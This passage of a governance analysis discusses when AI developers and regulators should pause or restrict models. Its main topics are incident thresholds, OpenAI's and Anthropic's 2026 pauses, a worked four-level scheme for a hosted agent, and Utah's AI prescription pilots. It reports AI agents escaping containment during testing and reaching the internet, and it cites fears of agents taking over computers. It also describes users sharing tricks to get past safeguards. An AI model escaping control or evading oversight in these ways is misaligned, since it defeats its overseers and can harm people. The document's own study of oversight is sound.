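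| OpenAI, September | One agent reaching the internet | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | Gap closed, further red-teaming done |
| Anthropic, training delay | A decision that the next generation needs higher standards | Start of pretraining | Anthropic satisfied with its progress in January |
| Anthropic, release pause | Misuse filters too weak for more capable models | Public access to new frontier models | Better filters |
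| Anthropic, 14-day wait | Completion of a new frontier model | Its use in research on more capable AI | 14 days have passed |

None of these triggers is an incident rate. OpenAI paused after single events, and in the summer also after a warning about a future model. Anthropic based its training delay and release pause on a forecast of what more capable models could do without better safeguards. The 14-day wait depends only on the calendar, like the fixed cycle of open and closed days that Bin and colleagues proposed for lockdowns, so late or missing data can't affect it.

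The companies could calculate incident rates, because they know exactly how many tests they run. Anthropic's three incidents in 141,000 runs are a rate of about 21 per million. But with only three events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 4 and 62 per million, even if the incidents were independent. They may not have been, since all three happened in tests with outside partners. If Anthropic then fixed the problem, it would need roughly 240,000 further runs without an incident before the probability of seeing none at an unchanged rate fell below 5%.

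This is one reason the release conditions depend on evidence of a repair, as with Waymo's freeway ban. Deliberately attacking the defences is a much faster way to test them than counting incidents, but it finds only the weaknesses that the attackers think of.

### Capability thresholds

OpenAI's concern about Astra came from a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer must add safeguards or hold a model back. The developer tests the model against the threshold and decides which protections the model needs before release, so it can act before anyone has been harmed.

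A capability threshold is therefore a precaution, not a feedback rule. An Italian region could leave the red tier once infections fell, but holding back a model does not make it less capable. The restriction can end only when the safeguards are good enough, so a company has to measure the safeguards as well as the model's abilities.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compared the thresholds that three leading companies had published for cyberattacks:

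- **OpenAI** has two levels. A model is at the High level if, for example, it can automate entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is at the Critical level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and exploit them without human help.
- **Google DeepMind** has one threshold, based on how much additional harm the model is likely to cause.
- **Anthropic** has none. Its February 2026 policy dropped cyberattacks as a category, after an earlier version had left the threshold undefined.

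Astra might therefore have crossed a threshold at OpenAI that had no counterpart at Anthropic. Anthropic's release pause can't have been triggered by a cyber threshold unless the company has since added one. Companies also often rely on private tests, so outsiders can hardly check whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum standard based on expected harm. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the damage per success. They then subtract the harm that would occur without AI and adjust the result for how freely people can use the model.

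Suppose a model would add $2 billion of damage a year if it were open to the public, but only a twentieth of that if it were limited to vetted customers. Under a limit of $1 billion, the company could offer the model to vetted customers, at $100 million of expected damage, but not to everyone. A company using this calculation can adjust access gradually.

Most of the inputs are guesses, which weakens this approach. Anterola and colleagues describe their cyber figures as illustrative and found too little evidence to set any limit for biological weapons. Incident records could improve these estimates even where incidents are too rare to trigger restrictions directly.

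The frameworks also did not fully cover the stage at which the 2026 incidents happened. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to models the company has released, and to internal use only in some cases where a model might get around oversight. But the agents escaped during testing and training. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that it needed an approach beyond its existing safety framework.

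### When the first incident could be a catastrophe

Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face break-in, and it did little economic damage. Amodei still considers it a serious warning, because more capable agents with similar faults could cause a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents could take control of computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If he is right, a rule triggered only by serious harm might not take effect until it is too late.

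In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen argue more generally that regulators should act early, on incomplete evidence, when harm can spread quickly through connected systems. For example, a regulator could tighten safety standards after interim red-teaming results, without waiting for the final ones. OpenAI did much the same when it tightened controls because Astra might be at the Critical level.

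The paper's main reason for acting early is that the damage from waiting often multiplies, while the cost of an early restriction usually grows at a steady rate. Suppose that damage starts at $1 million and doubles every week, while a restriction costs $2 million a week. After six weeks, the damage has reached $64 million and the restriction has cost $12 million. The paper also argues that the case for a lockdown is strongest early on, when officials know least, because later the disease may have spread too far to contain.

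The argument is convincing for harms that spread in this way, but it doesn't justify restrictions on every new model. Kolt and colleagues limit it to risks likely to spread fast, and suggest looking at how closely an AI system is connected to others. They leave the thresholds to future work. Their assumption about the losses from restrictions may also fail for a company in a race. If better models help to build the next ones, the losses from falling behind can multiply too.

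Smaller incidents can still be useful evidence when the catastrophe people fear is rare. The July break-in was a small incident, and it led OpenAI to pause and Amodei to call for a slowdown. Near misses are most informative when they have the same causes as the feared catastrophe.

Acting after the first escape is safer than waiting for more. Suppose that one escape in a hundred turns into a catastrophe, independently of the others. A company that waits for ten escapes before it restricts anything runs a risk of almost 10% of at least one catastrophe. If it acts after the first, the risk is 1%. OpenAI's single-event trigger therefore makes much more sense for escapes than for hospital admissions, where one extra patient means almost nothing.

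More capable models make past near misses less reassuring. If the share of escapes that turn catastrophic rises from 1% to 20% as models improve, a long record of harmless escapes is no reason to relax. The number of near misses a company finds also depends on how hard it looks. Anthropic found its three only by going through old records.

Reacting to every alarm can be disruptive, but the first response can be small. Pausing one training run for an hour delays work only slightly even if the alarm is false, so staff can do it often. OpenAI reserved the broader pause for a confirmed escape, which is a reasonable way to keep the trigger sensitive while limiting disruption.

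### Pausing while competitors continue

A company that pauses alone gives its competitors time to catch up or pull ahead. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes intense pressure on each company not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing the whole field. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma. Each company does better by continuing, whatever the others do, even if all of them would prefer that everyone slow down.

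Amodei calls six weeks a "very substantial" delay, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, six weeks would be almost half its lead. But if the AI Futures Project's simulation is roughly right, Anthropic loses only a few days of progress in capabilities. The commercial loss is probably larger, since customers get new models later and may go elsewhere.

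Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. The rise is weak evidence that the delay did not worry investors, because rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

Caution can also help a company recruit. In Amodei's experience, some recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and competitors take more interest in the practice when they hear this. This may lead rivals to adopt practices that are easy to copy, but they seem much less likely to give up six weeks of training to win over a few job candidates.

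A pause by one company also gives the public limited protection. If Anthropic withholds a model that could help criminals attack computer networks, the criminals can use a competitor's model, provided it is good enough. An AI company cannot bind its rivals to the same terms, as California's DMV can with driverless-taxi companies.

Competitors are more likely to join a pause if they can see that it is real. Anthropic has said that a collective pause would require the leading companies to take part and credibly show that they had slowed down, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he doubted the company really wanted to slow down. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing"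 rather than ad hoc decisions.

Anthropic has given outside assessors, including the evaluation organisation METR, access similar to that of its employees. The assessors should be able to check whether a training run has begun, whether filters work as described, and who has used a new model in its first 14 days.

It is harder to establish what the company would have done otherwise. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining some models and would have used its computers for later training stages anyway. Assessors could compare the delay with the company's earlier plans, if those plans were specific enough.

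The 14-day wait raises a similar problem because it covers only research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Better software for finding errors in training data could make a model both safer and more capable. An assessor can see from the records that a researcher used the new model, but may have to rely on the researcher to say why.

Amodei wants a law that would apply to all leading developers, with a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days. He also wants the government to be able to block dangerous training and releases, a power that California's and New York's AI laws do not provide. Lifland supports that power but expects disputes over individual decisions, because the science of assessing AI risks is still immature. He prefers to cap the computing power that companies can use for AI research. Such a cap would be crude, but an assessor could check compliance without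 deciding whether a model is safe.

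## A staged scheme for a hosted AI model, worked through

OpenAI and Anthropic had too few incidents in 2026 to base restrictions on an incident rate. A feedback rule would suit a widely used product with small, frequent harms much better. The example here is a hosted model that carries out tasks on people's computers and accounts, such as sorting files, sending emails and paying invoices. Its developer wants limits that tighten when incidents become more common and relax when they become rarer. The numbers are invented, except those with a named source.

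Users give the model 10 million tasks a week. An incident is a task in which the model deletes, sends or spends something without permission and the developer's staff confirm that the user suffered a loss. The normal hazard rate is 2 incidents per million tasks, or 20 incidents a week.

### Four levels and their thresholds

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts a developer's options for restricting a released model into five groups: blocking or approving particular users, limiting how often people can use the model, removing features or abilities, banning certain uses, and shutting the model down. Developers have since used several of these options, for instance in the 2026 pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic.

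The scheme combines such levers into four levels:

| Level | Limits | Tasks per week | Starts when incidents per million tasks in a week reach | Ends when the rate over four weeks is at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard filters, abusive accounts blocked | 10 million | – | – |
| 2 | Every account limited to 60% of its recent use | 6 million | 3 | 2.5 |
| 3 | Vetted customers only, and a person confirms every payment or deletion | 2 million | 6 | 2.5 |
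| 4 | Model withdrawn, tests by staff only | None | 12 | Evidence of a repair replaces the rate |

At normal use, 3 incidents per million tasks is 30 a week. The developer can tighten restrictions after any week's count, by more than one level if necessary. It can relax them only one level at a time, after at least four weeks.

Level 2 cuts every account by the same share to keep the mix of users and tasks roughly constant. If it excluded the heaviest users instead, the hazard rate could change simply because different people were using the model.

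O'Brien and colleagues recommend automatic triggers when failures happen fast or a developer has committed to a threshold, and manual triggers when monitoring misses a problem or a case needs careful thought. In this scheme, Levels 2 and 3 start automatically, so nobody can do what Austin did and raise the threshold as the count approaches it. Staff can still tighten the limits earlier, for example after a single very serious incident.

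Level 4 needs a human decision, because withdrawing a model can break products that other companies have built on it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many businesses depended on them. Withdrawing a model after years of use would be much harder. They therefore advise developers to allow for possible restrictions in their contracts and to arrange fallbacks for essential services in advance.

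The indicator gives every incident the same weight, so an emptied bank account counts as much as a deleted holiday photo. The developer could weight incidents by the size of the loss, in line with Banerjee and Raju's definition of risk as the expected magnitude of harm. But a few large losses would then make the weekly figure much more erratic.

### What a trigger of 30 can detect

The weekly count varies by chance even if the model stays the same. If incidents happen independently, a week with 20 expected incidents has 30 or more about 2% of the time, which means a false alarm roughly every 46 weeks. Each false alarm keeps the model at Level 2 for at least four weeks, so the developer would spend about 8% of the time under restrictions unnecessarily.

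If a faulty update doubles the hazard rate, the developer can expect 40 incidents a week, and the chance that the count reaches 30 in the first full week is about 96%. Smaller increases are harder to catch. If the hazard rate rises by half, that chance is only about 52%.

The developer could wait for two weeks in a row with 30 or more incidents before acting. False alarms would then occur about once in 40 years, and the rule would still detect a doubling of the incident rate within two weeks 92% of the time. But the extra week at the doubled rate would allow about 20 additional incidents, while a false alarm prevents users from completing 16 million tasks. If most incidents are deleted photos, waiting is probably worth it.

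These figures hold only if the incidents are independent, and Waymo's clusters of lane incursions suggest they may not be. If each fault in the imaginary model caused exactly three incidents, the false-alarm rate would rise from 2% to 14%, or about one week in seven. Staff should therefore count separate faults as well as incidents.

The method works badly for rare harms. Suppose that the model empties somebody's bank account once in ten weeks on average. A single case in a week is no sign of a change, because nearly one week in ten has one anyway. Over a whole year, the developer can expect 5.2 cases at the normal rate and 10.4 at twice that rate, and these overlap considerably:

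| Trigger: cases in a year | False-alarm rate | Chance of catching a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8% | 71% |
| 10 | 4% | 59% |
| 11 | 2% | 47% |

To tell the two rates apart as reliably as the weekly count does for ordinary incidents, the developer would need a period with 20 expected cases, which is 200 weeks, or almost four years. The developer would do better to investigate every case of an emptied bank account and restrict payments if the same fault returns after a repair.

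### Harm that follows use and harm that spreads

Suppose that 15 days pass between a change in the hazard rate and the restriction: up to seven for the week to end, five for staff to confirm the incidents, and three to decide and apply the new level. The EU and California usually allow 15 days just to report a serious incident. Banerjee and Raju describe a monitoring method that could make confirmation faster. It combines many automatic judgements with a few human ones and still guarantees a limit on false alarms.

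Halving use of the model halves the incidents at once, as with the capped taxi fleet. In an epidemic, halving contacts changes only how fast infections grow or shrink from their current level, because people already infected can still pass the virus on.

A delay still matters when use is growing. If use doubles every 90 days, incidents grow by 12% in 15 days, from 20 to about 22 a week. If the developer relied on the AI Incident Database, where incidents appeared an average of 170 days late, weekly incidents would grow 3.7-fold during the delay, to 74. Users would suffer about 500 more incidents over those 170 days than if use had stayed constant. But the developer could then cap use at 10 million tasks, and incidents would return to 20 a week immediately.

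Casella's condition gives a very different result for harm that spreads by itself. It requires the total delay to be less than 0.225 doubling times, so a delay of 15 days is acceptable only if the harm takes more than 67 days to double. With a delay of 170 days, the doubling time must exceed 756 days. If use doubled every 90 days, it would meet the first limit but fall far short of the second.

However, the condition does not apply to the deleted files and wrong payments in this scheme. It assumes that harm today causes more harm tomorrow, so any excess the developer fails to remove keeps growing. But one user's deleted file does not cause another user to lose a file. The number of incidents grows only because more people use the model, and the developer directly controls the number of users.

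A shared trick for getting round the model's safeguards spreads more like a virus. If the number of people using it doubles every five days, that number grows eightfold during the 15-day delay. Suppose each user passes the trick on to three others. Even if halving use of the model also halved this number, each user would still pass the trick on to 1.5 others, and the misuse would keep growing.

If the developer can block the trick on its servers, the trick stops working for everyone at once, whereas a health ministry can't vaccinate a whole country overnight. A weekly average is too slow for misuse that spreads, so this kind of misuse needs its own rule. For example, staff could be required to close any loophole within a day of its third confirmed use.

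Changing how much people use a model can also change the hazard of each use. In a scenario by O'Brien and colleagues, a company raises the number of prompts that users can send per hour. Programs that run the model as an autonomous agent, which used to stall after a few minutes, become practical, and people use them for political destabilisation and industrial espionage. The old limit had prevented this type of misuse, so raising it increases the harm per prompt as well as the number of prompts. For the same reason, a cap can reduce harm by a larger proportion than it reduces use.

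### Corrections that are too strong

A developer can still cause waves of its own by reacting too strongly to old data, even when the harm does not spread. Suppose that it drops the four levels and adjusts use every week to keep incidents at 20. Its figures are one week old. If x is the number of incidents above 20 and k the strength of the response, then

x(next week) = x(this week) − k · x(last week)

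With k = 1, the developer cuts use by exactly the amount that would have removed last week's excess. This looks like the right correction, but it never settles down. Here are the weekly incidents if the count has been at 24 for two weeks:

| Week | k = 0.25 | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 1 | 23 | 22 | 20 | 18 |
| 2 | 22 | 20 | 16 | 12 |
| 3 | 21.3 | 19 | 16 | 15 |
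| 4 | 20.8 | 19 | 20 | 27 |
| 5 | 20.4 | 19.5 | 24 | 34.5 |

With k = 1, incidents are already back at 20 in week 1, but the developer is still acting on the earlier count of 24 and cuts again. The count then swings between 16 and 24 indefinitely. The swings grow if k is above 1 and die out if k is between 0.25 and 1. If k is 0.25 or less, the count approaches 20 without overshooting.

The four-level scheme avoids this problem in two ways. First, it uses the hazard rate, which a cap on use should not change, so a delay in the data gives the developer no reason to cut use again. Second, the four-week minimum stay is longer than the 15-day delay, so the developer can see the effects of any change before relaxing the limits.

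Restrictions can also cause incidents. For example, if a session length limit interrupts the model while it is moving files, some of them may get lost. The developer would then count the loss as evidence against the model and keep the restriction that caused it.

*When the Governor Becomes the Disturbance* (Ziegler, 2026) describes a small experiment with a similar mechanism. A supervising program blocked an AI agent, running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, from repeating actions that had failed. Ziegler made the supervisor's own tightening cause some of the failures. The agent found the right file in 83% of attempts without these added failures and in 33% when they were most frequent. Success rose to 75% when the supervisor intervened less often after causing failures. Each percentage comes from 48 attempts at six tasks.

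Ziegler imposed the failures and told the supervisor which ones it had caused, so the experiment cannot show how common the problem is. A developer would have to measure that itself, for example by exempting a random sample of users from a new restriction.

### Users who move to another model

The incident count can also fall while total harm rises. Level 2 removes 40% of use, or 4 million tasks a week. Suppose that users take 60% of those tasks to a model that nobody monitors and that causes twice as many incidents per task as the restricted model normally does. Whether the restriction helps then depends on why the developer imposed it:

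| Incidents per week | Before the restriction | On the restricted model | On the other model | Total after the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm, hazard rate unchanged | 20 | 12 | 9.6 | 21.6 |
| Real alarm, hazard rate doubled | 40 | 24 | 9.6 | 33.6 |

After a false alarm, the developer's own count falls by 40%, but total harm rises by 8%. After a real alarm, total harm falls by 16%, because the restricted model has become just as dangerous as the alternative. The rise in total harm after a false alarm makes false alarms considerably worse than the lost tasks alone would.

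If c is the share of use that the restriction removes, m the share of this that moves elsewhere, and h the hazard rate of the other model divided by that of the restricted one, total harm changes by

c × (m × h − 1)

The restriction increases harm whenever m × h is above one. The size of the cut affects only how large the change in harm is. If the alternative is twice as dangerous, the restriction increases harm when more than half of the lost use moves there.

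Nobody in this example counts incidents on the other model, so the developer would see only the 40% fall. A regulator could look for the uncounted harm in complaints to banks, or survey users about what they switched to. It could also impose the same level on every hosted model at once. Users could still switch to open-weight models, for which O'Brien and colleagues consider such restrictions largely unenforceable.

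The developer could also offer an older version of its model as a fallback. If most users accept it, their tasks stay on servers where staff can count incidents. O'Brien and colleagues suggest fallback systems mainly to protect customers from interruptions, but they could be just as useful for tracking harm.

### Deciding when to relax with less data

A restriction on use also removes some of the evidence that the developer needs to lift it, as with Waymo's freeway ban. At Level 2, the imaginary developer still has 24 million tasks in four weeks, which is plenty. At Level 3 it has 8 million, and its decisions become less reliable:

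| | Expected incidents in four weeks at the normal rate | Chance of relaxing if the model is back to normal | Chance of relaxing if the hazard rate is still doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | 48 | 96% | Below 0.01% |
| Level 3 | 16 | 87% | 1.6% |
| Level 4 | 0 | No data | No data |

Another weakness of Level 3 is that a low incident rate there doesn't show that the model would be safe without the restrictions. Vetted customers are probably more careful than the public, and a person confirms every payment and deletion. The scheme therefore returns to Level 2 before it returns to normal.

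Utah has found a way to collect evidence while an AI system is under tight restrictions. In October 2026, the company Nolla Health started a one-year pilot in which an AI prescribes creams and other topical treatments for acne without a visit to a doctor. These are the stages as the company described them, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026):

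| Stage | Patients | Review by physicians | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | No number given | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation | Until the pilot ends |

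ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes more frequent checks, with daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. To reach the next stage, the AI's prescriptions must match the physicians' judgement in 95% of cases, no patient may suffer a serious adverse event, and the state must approve the move in writing.

Physician review limits harm and also produces data. In the first stage, a physician can stop a bad prescription before it reaches the patient, and the disagreement still shows what the AI would have done on its own. A cap on the number of patients would prevent the same error only by keeping the AI from handling the case, so there would be no error to learn from.

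The 95% target is not a very strict test with only 100 patients. If each patient gets one prescription, a system that physicians would agree with 92% of the time in the long run has an 18% chance of passing. Nolla Health says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations in earlier cases, but a system at exactly 96% would still fail the test about 21% of the time. The absence of serious adverse events doesn't prove much either. Even if 500 patients have none, the true rate could still be as high as 6 in 1,000. This is easier to accept for acne creams than it would be for heart medication.

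The targets that ABC News reports cover only moves to a looser stage. A full feedback rule would also cover moves to a stricter one. The company still has a reason to avoid harm at every stage, because the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) forbids its terms of service from excluding liability for harm caused by the AI's outputs.

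The tightest stage can last for months, as an earlier pilot shows. Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. Physicians check the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and those of the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* records that the pilot was still in its first phase after about three months. The state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but it had little evidence of benefits because it had postponed most measurements of patient outcomes to later phases.

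In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend this pilot. The state refused in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), arguing that a physician was still reviewing every renewal and that the state could modify or cancel the pilot if the AI missed its safety benchmarks. The argument is reasonable for the first phase, but it does not settle whether the AI should move on to the next.

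The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires Doctronic to report how many requests its AI accepts and denies each month, and how often physicians agree. These reports give Utah the exposure figures that the incident-reporting laws in the EU, California and New York don't provide.

The imaginary developer could leave Level 4 in the same way. For the first 5,000 tasks after a repair, a reviewer must approve every action before the model carries it out. At 2 incidents per million tasks, the developer would expect only 0.01 incidents in those 5,000 tasks, so it has to count the unauthorised actions that reviewers stop. Suppose a normal model attempts one unauthorised action per 200 tasks. The developer can then expect 25 attempts, or 50 if the hazard rate has doubled. A limit of 36 attempts would distinguish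 the normal rate from the doubled one slightly better than a week of 10 million unreviewed tasks does. At two minutes per task, the review takes about 170 hours.

This works only if reviewers recognise the bad actions and if the stopped actions have the same causes as the real losses. A model that attempts many harmless deletions but rarely makes a wrong payment could fail the test, while one that attempts few deletions but often makes wrong payments could pass it.

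### A new version resets the hazard rate

Even without a restriction, the developer can lose its evidence when it replaces the model, because the new version can make different mistakes, so the old hazard rate may no longer apply. This is a minor problem for ordinary incidents, since a week at full use produces enough data, but a serious one for rare harms. If the developer releases a new version every eight weeks, it can expect 0.8 emptied bank accounts per version at the normal rate. A version with twice that rate would still have a 20% chance of causing none before the next version replaces it.

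Viruses change too, and new variants forced health authorities to revise their thresholds. But a developer chooses when to release a new version and can test it first. It could put each version through the 5,000-task review, then offer it to 10% of users while the rest keep the old one. If full use is expected to produce 2 incidents a week, the 10% group would need ten weeks to provide as much evidence as full use does in one. Most companies would probably not wait that long, so early decisions would have to depend mainly on the reviewed tasks.

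The hazard rate can also change while the version stays the same. O'Brien and colleagues note that users and researchers keep finding ways to make released models more capable, for example by connecting them to other software. A long record of safe use therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will stay safe, so the developer has to keep counting incidents at Level 1.

### A simulated regulator with incident-rate thresholds

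*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, an October 2026 paper by Dave, Truong and colleagues at Stanford and the University of British Columbia, describes a simulation with some of the parts needed to test such a scheme. The simulation includes six imaginary AI companies, their customers and funders, the media, and a regulator. Language models make the strategic decisions in some runs and fixed rules make them in others. Each run has 40 rounds, representing about three years.

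The regulator's thresholds for a low, medium and high response are incident rates of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25. It can issue warnings, demand disclosures, order audits or impose sanctions. In runs with fixed rules, it has to wait 3 to 10 rounds before reusing most of these measures, a delay much like a minimum stay.

All reported runs use the same three thresholds, so the simulation provides no evidence about which incident-rate threshold works best. The code also contains a stricter and a more lenient regulator, but Dave and colleagues report no results for either. They designed their experiments to find out whether keeping test questions secret makes AI benchmarks a better guide to user satisfaction.

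One example run illustrates the problem of delay. The leading company lost 36 percentage points of market share in a single round as customers reacted to a critical incident, but the regulator did not order an audit until five rounds later. The audit was also a weak response, because in this simulation an audit slows a company's research by 15% for three rounds and cannot stop the company from releasing a model.

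The thresholds may also be too low to distinguish a dangerous company from an ordinary one. The base rate is 0.20 incidents per company per round. If the regulator measures incidents in the same unit, a typical company exceeds the medium threshold unless its safety spending has reduced its rate.

To test the four-level scheme, researchers would need to change the simulation so that the regulator can cap the use of a company's model and incidents rise with the number of tasks. Currently, the base rate is the same for large and small companies. The simulation already lets customers switch companies, and one of the six offers an open-weight model. With these changes, researchers could vary the thresholds and count incidents across all six companies, including those caused by users who left the restricted company.
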